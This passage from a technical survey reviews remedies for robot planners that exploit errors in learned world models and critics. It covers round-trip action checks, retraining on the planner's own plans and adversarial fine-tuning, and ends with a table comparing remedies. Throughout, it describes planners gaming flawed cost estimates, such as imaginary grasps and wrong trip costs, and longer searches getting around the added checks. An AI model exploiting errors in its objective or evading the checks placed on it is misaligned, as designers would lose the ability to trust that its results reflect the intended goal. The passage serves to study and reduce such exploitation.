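The check added 0.2 to 3.1 percent to planning time, and its network trained in 15 minutes or less. On Wall, it cut the share of solved problems that the planner later lost from 52 to 10 percent. It also worked on Wall with another planner and world model, raising MPPI's success rate from 56 to 94 percent.

The check on single actions comes from *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026), which also infers actions from predicted states and adds the mismatch to the planning cost. Seo and colleagues report consistent improvements across four world models and six tasks, and their planner matched the usual accuracy with much less computation. The two checks have the same target when a world model predicts a state after every action. When it predicts a state only after each block of five actions, a check on single actions penalizes some plans merely for dividing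 up a movement in an unusual way. On TwoRoom, Tian and colleagues' network could predict the sum of a block almost perfectly, but its predictions of single actions were no better than guessing the average action. Because they used their own network, this comparison tests ACID's target rather than the complete original system.

By one measure, the round-trip check brings the effective objective closer to the designer's cost, at least among the plans the search was considering. In round 20 on Wall, 44 percent of a difference in predicted cost between plans carried over to their true costs without the check, and 80 percent did with it.

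On Reacher, where the actions are forces on the joints, the check raised success only from 37 to 41 percent. With replanning, it raised success on Cube from 70 to 81 percent but made almost no difference on Wall. On planners that rarely lost a good plan, it brought no significant gain and sometimes lowered success, in one case from 67 to 52 percent. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a planner loses good plans before adding the check.

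A longer search may also exploit the check. When the planner ran for 60 rounds instead of 30, success with the check fell from 76 to 65 percent on Wall, though it rose slightly on Cube. With the check, the planner searches for plans with low predicted cost and low mismatch, and some of these may still fail. For example, a robot arm's movement could match its actions exactly while the world model wrongly predicts that the cube is in the gripper.

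The check also does not test a critic's cost estimates. The hospital robot drives through the service passage just as its world model predicts, so its actions match the predicted movement even though the estimated cost of the trip is wrong.

Comparing predictions with real outcomes reveals errors that the predictions alone do not show. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) makes this comparison for models that generate actions and future camera images together. The robot carries out the actions, and researchers measure how far the real images are from the predicted ones. Because the robot must carry out each plan, this test can expose a flawed model but cannot screen thousands of plans during a search.

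### Retraining on the planner's own plans

Once a robot has carried out a bad plan, engineers can add the outcome to the training data. Sommer and Schilling did this after their planner learned to exploit imaginary grasps on Cube. They ran the planner, fine-tuned the world model on what really happened, and trained the planner again. Success rose from 92.7 to 95.0 percent with LeWorldModel and from 85.3 to 93.3 percent with PLDM. Doing nothing succeeds in 56 percent of these trials, so the planners had less room to improve than if that baseline were zero. False grasps became much rarer with LeWorldModel, but Sommer and Schilling say that retraining reduces exploitation without eliminating it.

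Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, had less success with the same idea. They planned by gradient with DINO-WM, carried out the plans in a simulator, and repeatedly trained the world model on the results. They also tried *adversarial fine-tuning*, which needs no simulator. For each recorded step, it looks for a small change to the latent state and the action that makes the prediction as wrong as possible, then trains the model on the changed input:

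$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\bigl\lVert f_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\;a_t+\delta_a)-z_{t+1}\bigr\rVert^2\right].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the world model, and $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ are the changes, which must stay within a set size. With replanning, the success rates were:

| Task | Gradient planner | After training on its own plans | After adversarial fine-tuning | Cross-entropy method, original model |
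|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |

After adversarial fine-tuning, the gradient planner did at least as well as the cross-entropy method on these tasks in about a tenth of the time. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of training to the shape of the predicted cost. In the original model, small changes to a plan can make the cost rise and fall sharply, and gradient steps get stuck in false low points. Training on the planner's own plans left this roughness almost unchanged, while adversarial fine-tuning smoothed the cost.

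A smoother model isn't necessarily more accurate. The formula changes the action but keeps the original next state $z_{t+1}$ as the target, although a different action would usually lead to a different state. The model therefore partly learns to ignore small changes in the action. This removed many errors that gradient planning exploited, and the gap between predicted and real outcomes shrank. But larger changes can worsen performance, so engineers have to find a suitable size by experiment. The tests do not show whether a stronger search would find errors outside the range of these changes.

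*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) changes the training target more directly, by training the world model on comparisons between recorded actions and alternatives as well as on ordinary prediction. This improved two existing world models and reduced the real error of their plans. The approach fits Min and colleagues' finding that errors in the differences between plans can matter more than a larger error shared by all the plans.

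Correcting the faulty positions in the Wall data raised success to between 82 and 85 percent, even higher than the round-trip check did, but someone had to discover the mistake first.

In his April 2026 lecture at Brown, LeCun recommended using model-predictive control instead of reinforcement learning, except when a plan does not produce the predicted outcome. Reinforcement learning would then adjust the world model or the critic. This would focus training on errors that affected a real choice. Engineers could tell whether to adjust the world model or the critic by checking whether the robot reached the predicted state.

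But the advice depends on accurate measurement. The hospital robot's high-cost trip through the courtyard would lead to a correction, while its trips through the service passage would not, because the robot has no rear sensor and the recorded cost soon matches the critic's estimate.

Retraining can bring the effective objective closer to the written cost, provided the records measure that cost correctly and the robot tries enough alternatives. Retraining corrects errors that a search has already found, but a harder search can find others, as new attacks on KataGo did after its developer trained it on the old ones.

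### The remedies compared

The entries on harder search combine the experiments with the arguments above, since few of the studies tested it directly.

| Remedy | Main price | Closer to the written cost? | Can a harder search get around it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging several critics | More computation | Yes, for errors that differ between critics | Yes, through shared errors |
| Penalty for disagreement | Avoids unfamiliar good plans | Partly; also favours familiar plans | Yes, through shared errors |
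| Staying near the data | Limited by what the data contain | No, limits damage | Yes, through errors near the data |
| Clipping actions | Excludes some good plans | No, limits damage | Yes, by combining ordinary actions |
| Stopping early | Practice problems; gives up later gains | No, limits damage | Not while the limit holds |
| Quantilizing | Lower scores; needs a trusted distribution | No, limits expected harm | Not by sampling more plans |
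| Round-trip check | Up to 3.1% more planning time; can hurt sound planners | Yes, for some world-model errors | Probably; success fell on Wall |
| Retraining on own plans | Real or simulated failures | Yes, where the records are right | Yes, through errors not yet found |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Extra training; sensitive to the size of the changes | Partly, by smoothing the model | Unknown |
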